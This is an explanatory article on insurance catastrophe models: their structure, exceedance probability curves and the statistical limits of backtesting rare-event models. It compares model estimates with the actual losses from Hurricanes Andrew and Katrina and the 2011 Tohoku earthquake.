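# How terrorism, pandemic and cyber catastrophe models compare with the losses that occurred

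## What a catastrophe model states, and four ways it can be wrong

A catastrophe model simulates many possible disasters on a computer and gives the probability of losses of each size. Insurers use such models to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to show regulators that they could survive a very bad year. They need the models because past claims provide too little data on rare disasters. An insurer can price car insurance from its own claims because thousands of accidents occur every year, but a great earthquake may strike a given city once in several centuries, so a few decades of claims contain almost no information about it.

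In the late 1980s modelling firms began to combine maps of insured property with scientific records of storms and earthquakes. Few insurers paid attention until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. According to *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, Andrew made eleven insurers insolvent, and the models came into wide use after the storm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, modelling firms extended the method to terrorism, and later to pandemics and cyber attacks. All three have since caused losses that can be compared with the models' projections. The comparison matters to the insurers and governments that carry these risks, and it is relevant to other attempts to quantify disasters with little precedent, including estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence.

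### From a disaster to a claim

Nearly all catastrophe models have the same four parts, which run one after another. The event set is the list of simulated disasters, each with a location, a physical severity and a yearly rate. Modellers estimate the rates from statistics where the record is long, as for hurricanes, and from scientific studies and expert opinion where it is short, as for earthquakes and terrorist attacks. The model calculates no loss for a disaster that is not in the event set.

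For each event, the model then computes the intensity at every insured site, such as the wind speed, water depth or strength of shaking. Damage functions convert that intensity into a repair cost, as a share of the cost of rebuilding, based on the building's construction, age and use. If an office would cost $2 million to rebuild and the wind at its address implies average damage of 30%, the expected repair cost is $600,000. This is an average over similar buildings. In the same wind, one office may lose its roof while its neighbour loses nothing, and the models use that spread as well as the average in later calculations.

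The last part, the financial module, applies the policy terms. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, and a limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If the office has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $500,000, the owner bears the first $50,000, and the insurer pays $500,000 of the remaining $550,000. Reinsurers may then cover part of what the insurer pays. If the storm costs the insurer $300 million over all its policies, and its reinsurers cover the $150 million of loss above the first $100 million, its net loss is $150 million.

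The parts with the weakest evidence differ by peril. Clark and colleagues note that hurricane event sets rest on long government records, while most of the thousands of damage functions rest on expert judgement. For bombs, engineers understand blast well, but estimates of the likelihood of an attack rest largely on the judgement of counterterrorism specialists. A model also needs the insurer to supply the location, construction and replacement value of each property, but in some markets insurers hold only totals by zone.

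### The exceedance probability curve

The main output of a catastrophe model is the exceedance probability curve, which gives, for each loss size, the chance that a year's loss is at least that large. Real curves come from many thousands of events, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. An invented insurer in a port town has a model containing one earthquake, one hurricane and one river flood. Each can happen at most once a year, independently of the others. The figures are insured losses before reinsurance.

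| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Chance that the year's largest loss is at least this size | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.4% | $1,000 million | $4 million | 0.4% | 250 years |
| Hurricane | 1% | $300 million | $3 million | 1.4% | 72 years |
| River flood | 5% | $40 million | $2 million | 6.3% | 16 years |

The fifth column gives the curve. A loss of at least $300 million occurs if the hurricane or the earthquake strikes, and the chance of that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.996), or about 1.4%. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, defines the return period as the inverse of this probability, so a 1.4% chance in any year is a return period of about 72 years. Such losses need not arrive every 72 years, and one is no less likely in the year after the last.

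The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $9 million. The insurer pays nothing in about 94 years out of 100 and at least $40 million in each of the others, so the average is useful for setting a premium but is a poor guide to next year's loss.

Insurers and regulators tend to read the curve at a few fixed points, which are the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year losses in the United States and the 1-in-200 in Europe. The port town's 1-in-200-year loss is $300 million, but its 1-in-250-year loss is $1,000 million, because the earthquake's yearly chance of 0.4% falls just short of the 0.5% that the 1-in-200 point requires. European and American supervisors would therefore get very different pictures of an insurer from the same model. In practice, models include thousands of events, which smooth out such jumps, but a single return period still does not show how much worse the rarer losses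 are.

The table uses the largest single loss in a year. Modellers also publish an aggregate curve, which uses the sum of the year's losses. In the port town the difference is small, because a flood and a hurricane occur in the same year only once in 2,000 years. The difference can be large for frequent perils such as windstorms and tornadoes.

With a realistic event set, modellers use simulation instead of the hand calculation. *Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2020) describes how AIR Worldwide, one of the oldest firms in the field, does this. The modellers generate, say, 10,000 possible versions of the coming year, calculate the insurer's loss in each, and rank the years from the worst down. The exceedance probability of a loss is its rank divided by 10,000, so the loss in the 40th-worst year has an exceedance probability of 0.4%, or a return period of 250 years. The port town's earthquake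 would occur in about 40 of the 10,000 years, so simulation gives the same answer as the hand calculation.

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), from the company that owns AIR, puts the average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes worldwide at $171 billion. The aggregate loss is $477 billion at the 1-in-100-year point and $606 billion at the 1-in-250-year point. The 1-in-100 figures for the separate regions add up to $694 billion, which is more than the worldwide figure of $477 billion because the worst years of different regions seldom coincide.

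These figures also change quickly from one edition to the next. In Verisk's 2021 edition the average annual loss was $87 billion, about half the present figure. Verisk reports that the value of property in the countries it models grew by about 7% a year from 2021 to 2025. Five years of growth at that rate would raise $87 billion to roughly $122 billion, so much of the remaining rise must come from new models, better data and revised views of the hazard. A fair backtest, which compares a model's earlier estimates with what then happened, has to use the edition that was on sale before the event. The vendors give little information about the margin of error. Clark and colleagues describe the curves as "fuzzy areas" rather than lines, and say the models do not usually produce confidence bands around them.

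### Models, scenarios and estimates after the event

Press reports often use "model" for three different products. A probabilistic model attaches a yearly probability to each size of loss. A scenario estimates what one specified disaster would cost if it happened, without estimating how likely it is. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) describes this as the "what if?" use of the terrorism models. An insurer picks a target and a truck bomb, and the software adds up the damage to nearby properties that the insurer covers.

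Insurers use both products, sometimes together. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, requires its syndicates (the groups of investors that underwrite its policies) to report what they would lose in a set of Realistic Disaster Scenarios. For the 2027 planning round, syndicates report those losses on the same form as their 1-in-30-year loss from all events in a year. The two numbers may be similar in size, but only the 1-in-30 figure is a claim about how often such a loss will occur, so only its probability can be too high or too low.

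*Swiss Re Says Wildfires, Storms, Floods Account for 92% of Global Insured Losses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re puts insured losses for 2026 at $148 billion if they return to their long-term trend, and at about $320 billion in a "modeled peak-loss scenario". Swiss Re presents the trend figure as the expected one and the $320 billion as a possible bad year, not a forecast. The $148 billion isn't directly comparable with Verisk's $171 billion, because Swiss Re projects a trend in losses, whereas Verisk averages over simulated years that include disasters rarer than any in the recent record.

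The third product is the loss estimate that a modelling firm issues after a disaster. For a hurricane, the firm enters the observed track and wind speeds into the later parts of the model, which calculate the damage, so it no longer has to judge whether such a storm will occur or where it will land. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) gives the best-known case, Hurricane Andrew. A few hours after the hurricane reached Florida, one modelling firm put the loss at $13 billion, about 16% below the final figure of $15.5 billion that the Academy gives. That was remarkably close for an estimate made so quickly in 1992. The estimate is good evidence about how the model handled intensity and damage, but it doesn't show whether the firm had given such a hurricane the right probability beforehand.

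### Economic loss and insured loss

Economic loss is all the damage an event causes, and insured loss is the part insurers pay. The insured loss across all insurers is usually called the industry loss. The ratio between economic and insured loss varies so much that neither can substitute for the other. An earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 caused an economic loss of about $12 billion, according to Verisk, and insurers covered less than $100 million of it. Windstorm Éowyn, which hit Ireland two months earlier, caused an economic loss of about €890 million, and estimates of the insured part run from €661 million to €765 million. A model that had projected an insured loss of $90 million for the Myanmar earthquake would have been close to the actual insured loss, but it would look wrong by a factor of more than 100 if compared with the $12 billion economic loss.

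Multiplying an economic loss by an average insured share does not give a reliable estimate of the insured loss. Verisk estimates that insurers have paid about 38% of the world's economic losses from natural disasters since 2015. Swiss Re puts the 2025 share at about 49% of $220 billion, according to Claims Journal. Applying the 38% to that year's economic loss would have understated the insured loss by some $24 billion. The share also varies by region, from 14% in Asia to 53% in North America, and by peril within a single country. Standard American home policies exclude flood, and in Kerr County, Texas, where floods killed many people in July 2025, only 2.5% of properties had flood insurance.

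AIR also reports a third measure, the insurable loss, which is what insurers would pay if every eligible property carried standard cover. In 2020 its average annual insurable loss for the world was $204 billion, compared with an insured loss of just under $100 billion. Vendors publish the insurable loss to show how much more cover insurers could sell, but readers can easily mistake it for a projection of claims. The year of a figure also matters, because at 7% growth a year the value of exposed property doubles in about a decade. An old loss and a new projection are therefore comparable only after one of them is adjusted.

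### Four errors

When a projection and a loss are in the same units and still differ, any part of the model could be wrong. Most of the possible errors are of four kinds, and the port town can illustrate each.

A missing event is a disaster that is not in the event set. Suppose a dam above the town fails on a dry day and the water causes an insured loss of $500 million. The model includes floods from rain but none from dam failure, so it gave this loss a probability of zero. Similarly, the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California began on an undocumented fault. Whole perils can also be missing. AIR left pandemic and cyber losses out of its 2020 world totals because it builds the event sets for those perils differently. Its models covered the kinds of event behind 93% of worldwide insured catastrophe losses from 2000 to 2019, but the share fell as low as 63% in individual years.

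A frequency error occurs when the model lists an event but gives it the wrong probability. If the true yearly chance of the port town's hurricane is 3% and the model uses 1%, the average annual loss is $15 million instead of $9 million, and a loss of at least $300 million has a return period of 30 years instead of 72. The insurer would be charging far too little, and a single hurricane would not prove this.

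A size error is a wrong figure for the damage. If the earthquake strikes exactly as simulated, but every builder in the region is busy and repairs cost 30% more than usual, the loss is $1,300 million instead of $1,000 million. Modellers call this demand surge, and Verisk reports that labour shortages and rebuilding delays have raised losses by 20% to 30% or more after large catastrophes. Omitting some of an event's consequences is also a size error, as when a model includes an earthquake but not the tsunami it causes.

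A coverage error is a mistake about what the policies cover. Suppose the river flood does the expected $40 million of damage but also cuts off the power, and shops on dry streets claim for lost trade. The insurer believed its policies covered lost trade only where the shop itself was damaged, but a court disagrees, and the bill rises to $90 million even though every physical quantity in the model was right. Coverage errors are most likely where there is silent exposure, which is cover for a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes. Insurers have often neither priced nor modelled this cover. Coverage errors can also favour the insurer, when an exclusion removes losses that the model had counted.

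The industry's lists of weak points partly overlap with these four. Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA aims to clarify cat model uncertainties* (2017) announced a guide that names five sources of uncertainty, starting with losses from perils and regions outside the model. The quality of the insurer's data and the frequency of events come next, according to Insurance Business' *LMA unveils new catastrophe modelling guide*. Poor data about the insured properties would usually cause a size error, because the model then applies a sound damage function to a wrongly described building.

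Scenarios and post-event estimates carry no probability, so they cannot contain a frequency error, though a list of scenarios can omit the disaster that happens. In a probabilistic model, errors in frequency and cost can also cancel. A hurricane with a 1% chance of costing $300 million adds $3 million to the average annual loss, and so does one with a 2% chance of costing $150 million. An insurer that checked only the average would not notice if its model had mistaken one for the other, so a close match between projected and actual totals is weaker evidence than it looks.

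Deliberate and novel perils are harder to model than storms and earthquakes because the record is short and attackers adapt to defences. Mitchell and Silke point out that the terrorism record is also incomplete, because the incident data behind the models consist mostly of attacks that succeeded to some degree, and a modeller without access to intelligence files cannot know how many plots the police stopped.

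## How much a short loss history can show about a rare-event model

A frequency error is hard to detect afterwards, because a run of years without a disaster fits a wide range of small probabilities. If an event has a 1 in T chance of occurring each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of 25 years without a disaster is therefore 88% if the true annual rate is 1 in 200, and 60% if it is 1 in 50.

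| True yearly chance | Chance of 25 years without the event | Event-free years before that chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% | 28 |
| 1 in 50 | 60% | 148 |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 298 |
| 1 in 200 | 88% | 598 |

The chance of 25 years without an event is 0.88 if the annual rate is 1 in 200, and 0.60 if it is 1 in 50. The ratio of these two chances, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the record favours one rate over the other. Here it is about 1.5, which is weak evidence for the lower rate, even though the two differ fourfold. By the usual convention, an analyst rejects a claimed rate if it would give the record less than a 5% chance. Rejecting 1 in 50 as too high would therefore take about 148 event-free years, and rejecting 1 in 200 would take about 598. Commercial catastrophe models have existed for about 40 years.

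By the rule of three, after n years without an event, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 25 years that is 12% (an exact calculation gives 11.3%), so a record that long with no events is still consistent with an average of one every eight or nine years.

A disaster is more informative than a period without one. If a modeller claims a rate of 1 in 200 years, one event in 25 years has a 12% chance and would not be very surprising. Two or more events have only a 0.7% chance, so an analyst would reject the claim. But two events seldom happen even when the claim is badly wrong. At a true rate of 1 in 50, a 25-year period contains two or more events only 9% of the time, so an insurer whose model understated the risk by a factor of four would usually not find out.

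### Earlier beliefs and new evidence

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing a loss record should equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst considers annual chances of disaster of 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 equally likely. After 25 quiet years, she will put a probability of 59% on 1 in 200, and her estimate of the chance of a disaster next year will fall from 1.25% to 1.11%. If the disaster then strikes in year 26, the odds shift by a factor of 4 towards the higher rate, and her probability for 1 in 200 drops to 27%. With these two rates, one disaster shifts the odds as much as about 91 quiet years do in the other direction.

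The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's starting opinion. An analyst who starts by considering every yearly chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible will arrive at 3.7% after the same 25 quiet years, more than three times the other analyst's figure. *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024), from the insurance broker WTW, describes how people react when a loss with a very long return period occurs a year after a model's release. People who trusted the model call the loss bad luck, while those who distrusted it call the model wrong. Both groups may be reasoning correctly. Someone who was 95% sure that the yearly chance was 1 in 200, with 1 in 50 as the only alternative, should still be 83% sure after one event, while someone who was 50% sure should now be 20% sure.

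Waiting for more data helps less than the length of the record would imply. As WTW points out, societies, businesses and the climate all change, so the risk at the end of a 148-year record would differ from the risk at its beginning.

### Why actual losses usually fall below the modelled average

Total losses over a short period can also differ greatly from modelled losses even when the model is exactly right. Suppose a model correctly gives a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss and no chance of any other loss. The average annual loss is $2 billion, which implies $40 billion over 20 years, but no 20-year period can produce that total. In 67% of 20-year periods nothing happens, and a critic could accuse the modeller of inventing $40 billion of losses. In another 27% there is one event, and the total is $100 billion, two and a half times the modelled figure. In the remaining 6% there are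 two or more events.

If a model correctly puts the annual chance of a loss at 2%, 67% of 20-year periods would have no loss. If the true chance were 1%, 82% would have none. A total of zero is therefore almost as likely when the model is correct as when it doubles the true chance. Over five years, the span of the modelling firms' hurricane projections for 2006–2010, there would be no loss 90% of the time even if the model were correct.

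When rare, large events make up much of the total loss, as in the distributions statisticians call heavy-tailed, the average of a short record is usually too low. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, reports in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that in some distributions of the 80/20 type, where a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. He also reports that it takes about 100 billion observations to estimate the mean of the 80/20 distribution as accurately as 30 observations estimate the mean of a bell curve. Insured losses are less extreme because policy limits and the finite stock of insured property cap them, but an average of a few decades of these losses will still usually be too low.

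Taleb instead estimates the shape of the distribution from the more numerous moderate losses and calculates the mean from that shape. For a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed curve, the mean is L × α/(α − 1), where L is the smallest loss and α measures how quickly large losses become rare. This uses the data better than a simple average does, but when the tail is very heavy, a small error in α can greatly change the mean. Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the mean from 6 times L to 11 times L. The method also assumes that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as the moderate ones.

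Even a model's own simulations may be too few to estimate the tail accurately. Dacorogna (2017), in *Approaches and Techniques to Validate Internal Model Results*, added up heavy-tailed risks for which he could calculate the exact answer, then compared that answer with simulation results. For moderately heavy tails, 100,000 to a million simulations were enough. With very heavy tails (α = 1.1) and strong dependence between the risks, a million simulations understated the average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases by 27% to 33%, and ten million did not correct the error. He considers the moderate case the usual one in insurance but makes exceptions for earthquakes, windstorms and pandemics.

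### Formal exceedance tests

Banks have a better-developed way of testing such numbers, because their data arrive daily. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only a given share of days, usually 1%. In *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, Kupiec (1995) proposed counting the days on which the loss exceeded the bank's figure and comparing their share with the promised one. If x of N days are exceedances, q = x/N is the observed share and p the promised one, the test statistic is

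2 ln[((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(N − x) × (q/p)^x].

The test statistic is zero when q equals p and grows as the difference between them increases. An analyst testing at the 5% significance level rejects the bank's model if the statistic exceeds about 3.84.

Kupiec's test often fails to detect a bad model. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell 2005), a Federal Reserve survey, reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed the model's threshold on 3% of days instead of the predicted 1%. The test has a 65% chance of detecting this with one year of daily data and about a 90% chance with two. The survey also notes that the formula fails when no loss exceeds the threshold, because it then takes the logarithm of zero. This happens occasionally for a bank, but an insurer testing a 1-in-200-year loss over 25 years has an 88% chance of seeing no exceedances if its model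 is right.

A bank records about 255 daily losses a year, while an insurer records one annual loss. To have the same 65% chance of detecting that a 1-in-100-year loss is happening three times as often as modelled, an insurer would need 255 years of data, and for a 90% chance it would need about 510. Dacorogna says there will never be enough data for a statistical test of the 1-in-200-year loss on which European rules base insurers' capital.

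A simple count of exceedances ignores their size, which is also evidence. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated a portfolio whose volatility changed over time and applied several tests to wrong models of it, using 250 days of data. The counting test rejected a model based on the previous 500 days' returns in only 23% of the simulations. Lopez then used a score that penalised large exceedances more than small ones. The 500-day model scored worse than the true one in only 52% of simulations, up from 38% when the score counted exceedances alone.

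### Tests of parts of a model

Validators cannot test the rare end of the curve directly, so they rely on partial tests, the easiest of which checks the frequent end. Each year, an insurer can record where its actual loss fell within the model's forecast range. Over many years those positions should spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in the worst tenth of the forecast. Dacorogna says this comparison tests the "belly" of the distribution rather than its tails. He adds that a healthy reinsurer reports a loss about one year in ten, so a model in which the company hardly ever loses money is probably too optimistic.

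Even here, if the model puts a loss at 1 in 10 years and the true rate is 1 in 5, an analyst testing 25 years of losses at the 5% significance level would detect the error only 38% of the time. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) compares a German windstorm model with the 22 years from 1999 to 2020. In ten of those years PERILS, a firm that collects insurers' loss data, reported no storm with an industry loss above €200 million. That count is compatible with a true share of quiet years anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017), a study of coastal flooding, found that estimates of the 20-year flood level needed about 60 years of data to stabilize, and estimates of the 100-year level about 70.

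The larger limitation is that frequent and rare losses may have different causes. In the invented port town, an insurer could check the flood claims for decades without learning anything about the earthquake.

Component tests check each part of the model against data specific to that part, which are often far more plentiful than data on total losses. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals* describes how the firm validated its flood models against $70 billion of claims from four decades of the US federal flood insurance programme. Claims on that scale can reveal a wrong damage function, but 40 years of them give much less information about how often a 1-in-200-year flood occurs at any one place.

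Some sciences can extend the record backwards. According to *Do French macroseismic intensity observations agree with expectations* (Rey et al., 2017), a full test of an earthquake hazard curve at the levels engineers care about would take many thousands of years of recordings, and mainland France installed its first suitable instruments in the mid-1990s. Rey et al. instead used several centuries of reports of shaking, though only for three fairly low levels of intensity. Geologists in southern Austria went further and compared a local hazard curve with 14,000 years of earthquake traces in lake sediment, but no comparable archive exists for cyber attacks.

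Component tests can also miss small errors that multiply together. If the event rate, the damage and the share that insurers pay are each 20% too low, each may pass its own test, but the modelled average loss will be about half the true one.

A hindcast runs the model on past disasters and compares the result with the recorded losses. Analysts must first adjust old losses for growth in the property exposed. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, 1999) multiplied each hurricane's economic loss by factors for inflation, wealth per person and coastal population. The 1938 New England hurricane caused $306 million of damage, which became $16.6 billion in 1995 terms (306 × 11.75 × 2.224 × 2.08). For the storms of 1952–1995, the insured losses from AIR's model came to 56% of the adjusted economic losses, close to the roughly 50% that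 insurers had paid in recent storms. Like the early estimate for Hurricane Andrew, this supports the model's damage calculations but not its storm frequencies, because both sets of losses were calculated from the same list of storms.

Pielke and colleagues also explain why a hindcast needs a baseline. In the 1880s a forecaster issued daily predictions of "tornado" or "no tornado" and was right 96.6% of the time. Predicting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2% of the time. They propose the adjusted loss record as the baseline for catastrophe models, so a model shows skill only if it does better than the record.

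A good hindcast is weaker evidence when the modeller built the model from the same history. RMS's *Principles of Model Validation* (2012) says the firm calibrated its baseline US hurricane model to the long-term record of Atlantic storms. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) describes the usual way of building an event set as copying and varying a few hundred historical events to produce tens of thousands. However, a flaw in the reconstruction of a past storm may not appear in the simulated storms, because modellers construct the two differently. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2019) therefore treats the gap between reconstructed losses and actual claims as a hint about the model's quality that needs further analysis. WTW adds a stricter condition, that no other plausible model should fit the past equally well. Few rare-event models could meet it, since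 models with very different tails can fit the same past equally well.

Pooling short records from many places can substitute for a long record in one place. Twenty-five years in each of 100 independent regions provide 2,500 region-years, in which a 1-in-200-year flood should occur 12 or 13 times. A record with none would be overwhelming evidence against the claimed rate. But if the regions fall into groups of ten that always flood together, there are only 250 independent group-years, and the chance of no flood rises to 29% even if the claimed rate is right. Tasan, Beauval and colleagues (2014) describe seismologists who pooled records from Japan's dense network of instruments and reduced the whole hazard map to one average probability. Such a test can detect an error in the average, but a map that overstates the hazard in the north and understates it in the south may pass.

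For some perils, records from different places can't be pooled to make up for a short history. *Scientific Understanding and the Risk from Extreme Space Weather* (Hapgood, 2009) contrasts flash floods, which occur independently in many places, with solar storms, which affect the whole Earth at once and would take many centuries to observe in sufficient numbers. Pandemics and worldwide software failures resemble solar storms in this respect. Pooling the claims of many insurers improves estimates of damage but does little for estimates of frequency, because the insurers all suffered the same few events.

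Many buyers and regulators compare models with one another. If two models give very different answers, at least one is wrong, and Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform, says that results vary considerably between developers. Agreement is less informative, because competing firms draw on much the same historical records and scientific literature and can share a mistake. Where the record is thin, they may also consult the same few experts.

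None of these tests is good at finding an event missing from the model. To find one, Dacorogna recommends reading through the simulated years in which the company goes bankrupt and checking whether they are credible and whether any known scenario is absent. This check can find only omissions that a reviewer thinks of.

After a disaster, modellers and journalists often attach a return period to it, such as "1 in 200 years", and that number usually comes from a model. If a firm calculates one for a new kind of event, such as the CrowdStrike software outage of July 2024, it is using the same model that the event might have tested. With 100 independent combinations of region and peril, a 1-in-200-year event will occur somewhere in 39% of years even if every model is perfect, and because of selection, people will notice that event and not the 99 combinations without one. The return period is evidence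 about the model only if the modeller published the loss curve beforehand and the analyst chose the region and the measure of loss without knowing where disaster would strike.

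## Natural disaster models from Hurricane Andrew to the Tohoku earthquake

Catastrophe models have their best evidence on storms and earthquakes, because instruments have recorded both for about a century and engineers understand how wind and shaking damage buildings. The models' record on Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, is therefore a baseline for judging models of terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks. Modelling firms published loss estimates within days of each disaster, which makes it possible to separate errors in estimating damage from events that the models left out.

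### Hurricane Andrew, 1992

Karen Clark, who founded AIR in 1987, recalls in The Insurer's *Karen Clark* that before Hurricane Andrew most of the industry used the premiums it collected to estimate its possible losses and did not track the value of the coastal property it insured. Hurricanes were scarce in the 1970s and 1980s while people moved to the coast in large numbers, so claims from those decades did not reliably indicate what the next storm would cost. The costliest hurricane before Andrew was Hugo in 1989, which cost insurers $4 billion. According to Insurance & Technology, many insurers had come to regard $7 billion as the maximum loss.

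Within hours of Andrew's landfall on August 24, 1992, AIR estimated the insured loss at $13 billion and faxed the figure to its 30 or so clients. One of them bet Karen Clark five pounds that the loss would stay below $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022). In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark quotes a Lloyd's underwriter who asked, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" She admits that she did not fully believe AIR's figure herself. The final loss was $15.5 billion in 1992 dollars, of which $15.0 billion was in Florida, according to AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later*.

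Insurers' estimates of their own claims were much further off. A month after the storm, Prudential, the largest American insurer, raised its estimate fourfold to more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992). It said that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of insured value, whereas Andrew was destroying 50% on average. If Prudential had first assumed the usual maximum, the heavier damage would explain an increase of only 25% to 67%, so most of the rise must have had other causes, such as the number or value of the houses in the storm's path.

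*Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that insurers should have expected such a loss. Andrew's top winds were nearly the same as Hugo's, but Andrew hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina, where Hugo had struck. Clark wrote that Andrew was not a rare event, and that a severe hurricane in New England could cost insurers more than $20 billion. Katrina cost insurers more than that thirteen years later, though in a different region. Clark was therefore right about the size of loss insurers had to prepare for, but one such storm in thirteen years is weak evidence about how often they occur.

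Andrew's wind speed is less certain than the closeness of AIR's estimate implies. In the same article Clark placed the storm in Category 4 and corrected newspapers that had called it Category 5, but AIR's retrospective lists it as Category 5. A modeller who fits damage functions to Andrew's claims will infer sturdier houses if she uses the higher wind speeds.

Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) describes new reinsurers in Bermuda that began using models after Andrew to price earthquake and hurricane cover, which insurers had previously priced mostly by rules of thumb. Clark says in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017) that the models' basic structure is the same as before the storm. The bigger change was that insurers began to count what they insured. Jayanta Guin, AIR's head of research, later estimated that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers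 $57 billion, nearly four times the original loss, because of the property built since.

### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

When Katrina reached the Gulf Coast at the end of August 2005, RMS estimated the insured loss at $10–25 billion and AIR estimated it at $12–26 billion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina damage estimates range from 9 to 26 billion*. RMS raised its range to $20–35 billion on September 2, after aerial and ground surveys of the wind and surge damage and new reports on offshore oil platforms. Insurance Journal's *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion* (2005) reports that this range still excluded the flood in New Orleans, which began when the levees broke. A week later RMS included the flood and raised the range to $40–60 billion. The flood accounted for $15–25 billion of the new estimate, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Flood Adds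 $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses* (2005), and RMS thought the economic loss might exceed $125 billion.

The midpoint of RMS's range therefore rose from $17.5 billion to $50 billion in less than two weeks. About $20 billion of that increase came from the flood. The other $12.5 billion came from wind, surge and offshore damage, which RMS had included from the start but underestimated.

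The flood was a missing event. Sugier (2020), head of property at the reinsurer Liberty Mutual Re, writes in *Towards the predictable pandemic* that reinsurers' models routinely included hurricanes but not the failure of flood defences. Analysts often start a loss estimate after a hurricane from the simulated storms that most resemble the real one, a practice that Holborn (2005), a reinsurance broker, described at an actuarial seminar two weeks after the landfall. If no simulated storm breaches a levee, even the best match leaves out the flood.

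Holborn also warned against calling Katrina a 500-year loss based on a model. The simulated storms had only a few characteristics, such as central pressure, radius, forward speed and a simplified track, and the model calculated losses by running these storms on the insurers' coded files of insured property. Any mistakes in those files would have carried over into the modelled loss.

Repair costs added to the uncertainty. Builders in Florida were still repairing damage from the 2004 hurricanes when Katrina first came ashore there. Days before the levees broke, Claims Journal (2005) reported that AIR had added a demand surge factor to its software for several storms in close succession.

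The flood exclusion in standard American property policies was another problem. Verisk's *AIR Worldwide Estimates Total Property Damage from Hurricane Katrina's Storm Surge* puts the water damage, insured or not, at $22.6 billion for the New Orleans flood, $16.2 billion for the surge elsewhere in Louisiana and $5.2 billion for the surge in Mississippi and Alabama. Guin said that insurers did not know how much of this they would have to pay. Each additional 10% would cost them about $4.4 billion. AIR gave its clients the total so that each could apply its own assumption.

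On October 4 Property Claim Services (PCS), whose tally the industry had accepted as the final figure for Andrew, put Katrina's insured property loss at $34.4 billion, from more than 1.6 million expected claims. This preliminary figure, from Verisk's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005), is about a third above the top of AIR's range at landfall and below the bottom of RMS's last range. However, RMS had included offshore platforms, while the PCS figure covers homes, businesses, vehicles and boats. Such early totals tend to rise. In Intelligent Insurer's *Nat cat losses could climb as high as $300bn*, Swiss Re calls the underestimation of losses an "industry-wide phenomenon". After its engineers had surveyed the damage, AIR settled on $26.1 billion for wind, surge and flood together, 24% below the PCS figure and about half the midpoint of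 RMS's range.

After 2005 the modelling firms raised the hurricane frequencies they assumed for the next five years. RMS also began to call the largest disasters "Super Cats" if the consequences of the initial damage, such as broken flood defences, evacuation and economic disruption, added much to the loss. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake was such a disaster, but the firms' Japanese earthquake models still left out the tsunami, its main secondary hazard.

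### The Tohoku earthquake, 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured about 450 km of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northern Japan. Each full unit of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy released.

Japan's official hazard maps of 2009 did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake. Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues, who had worked on the maps, explain why in *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan* (2012). The assessors divided the sea floor off north-eastern Japan into eight zones and assumed that each would repeat the earthquakes in its historical record. Off Miyagi, in the area that ruptured in 2011, they expected a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, with a 99% probability within 30 years. In the neighbouring zone, towards the trench, they expected magnitude 7.7, or 8.0 if the two zones ruptured together. The largest earthquake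 they assumed had a magnitude of 8.2.

For each zone, the maps also needed a maximum magnitude for earthquakes that the assessors had not listed. The mapmakers used the magnitude of the largest such earthquake on record, which was between 7.0 and 7.5. In two zones the assessors had so little evidence that they wrote "Unknown", and the mapmakers set the limit there at 7.0, the lowest on the map. Some seismologists had warned that past maximum magnitudes might be too low as limits, but many others opposed any limit above the largest known event.

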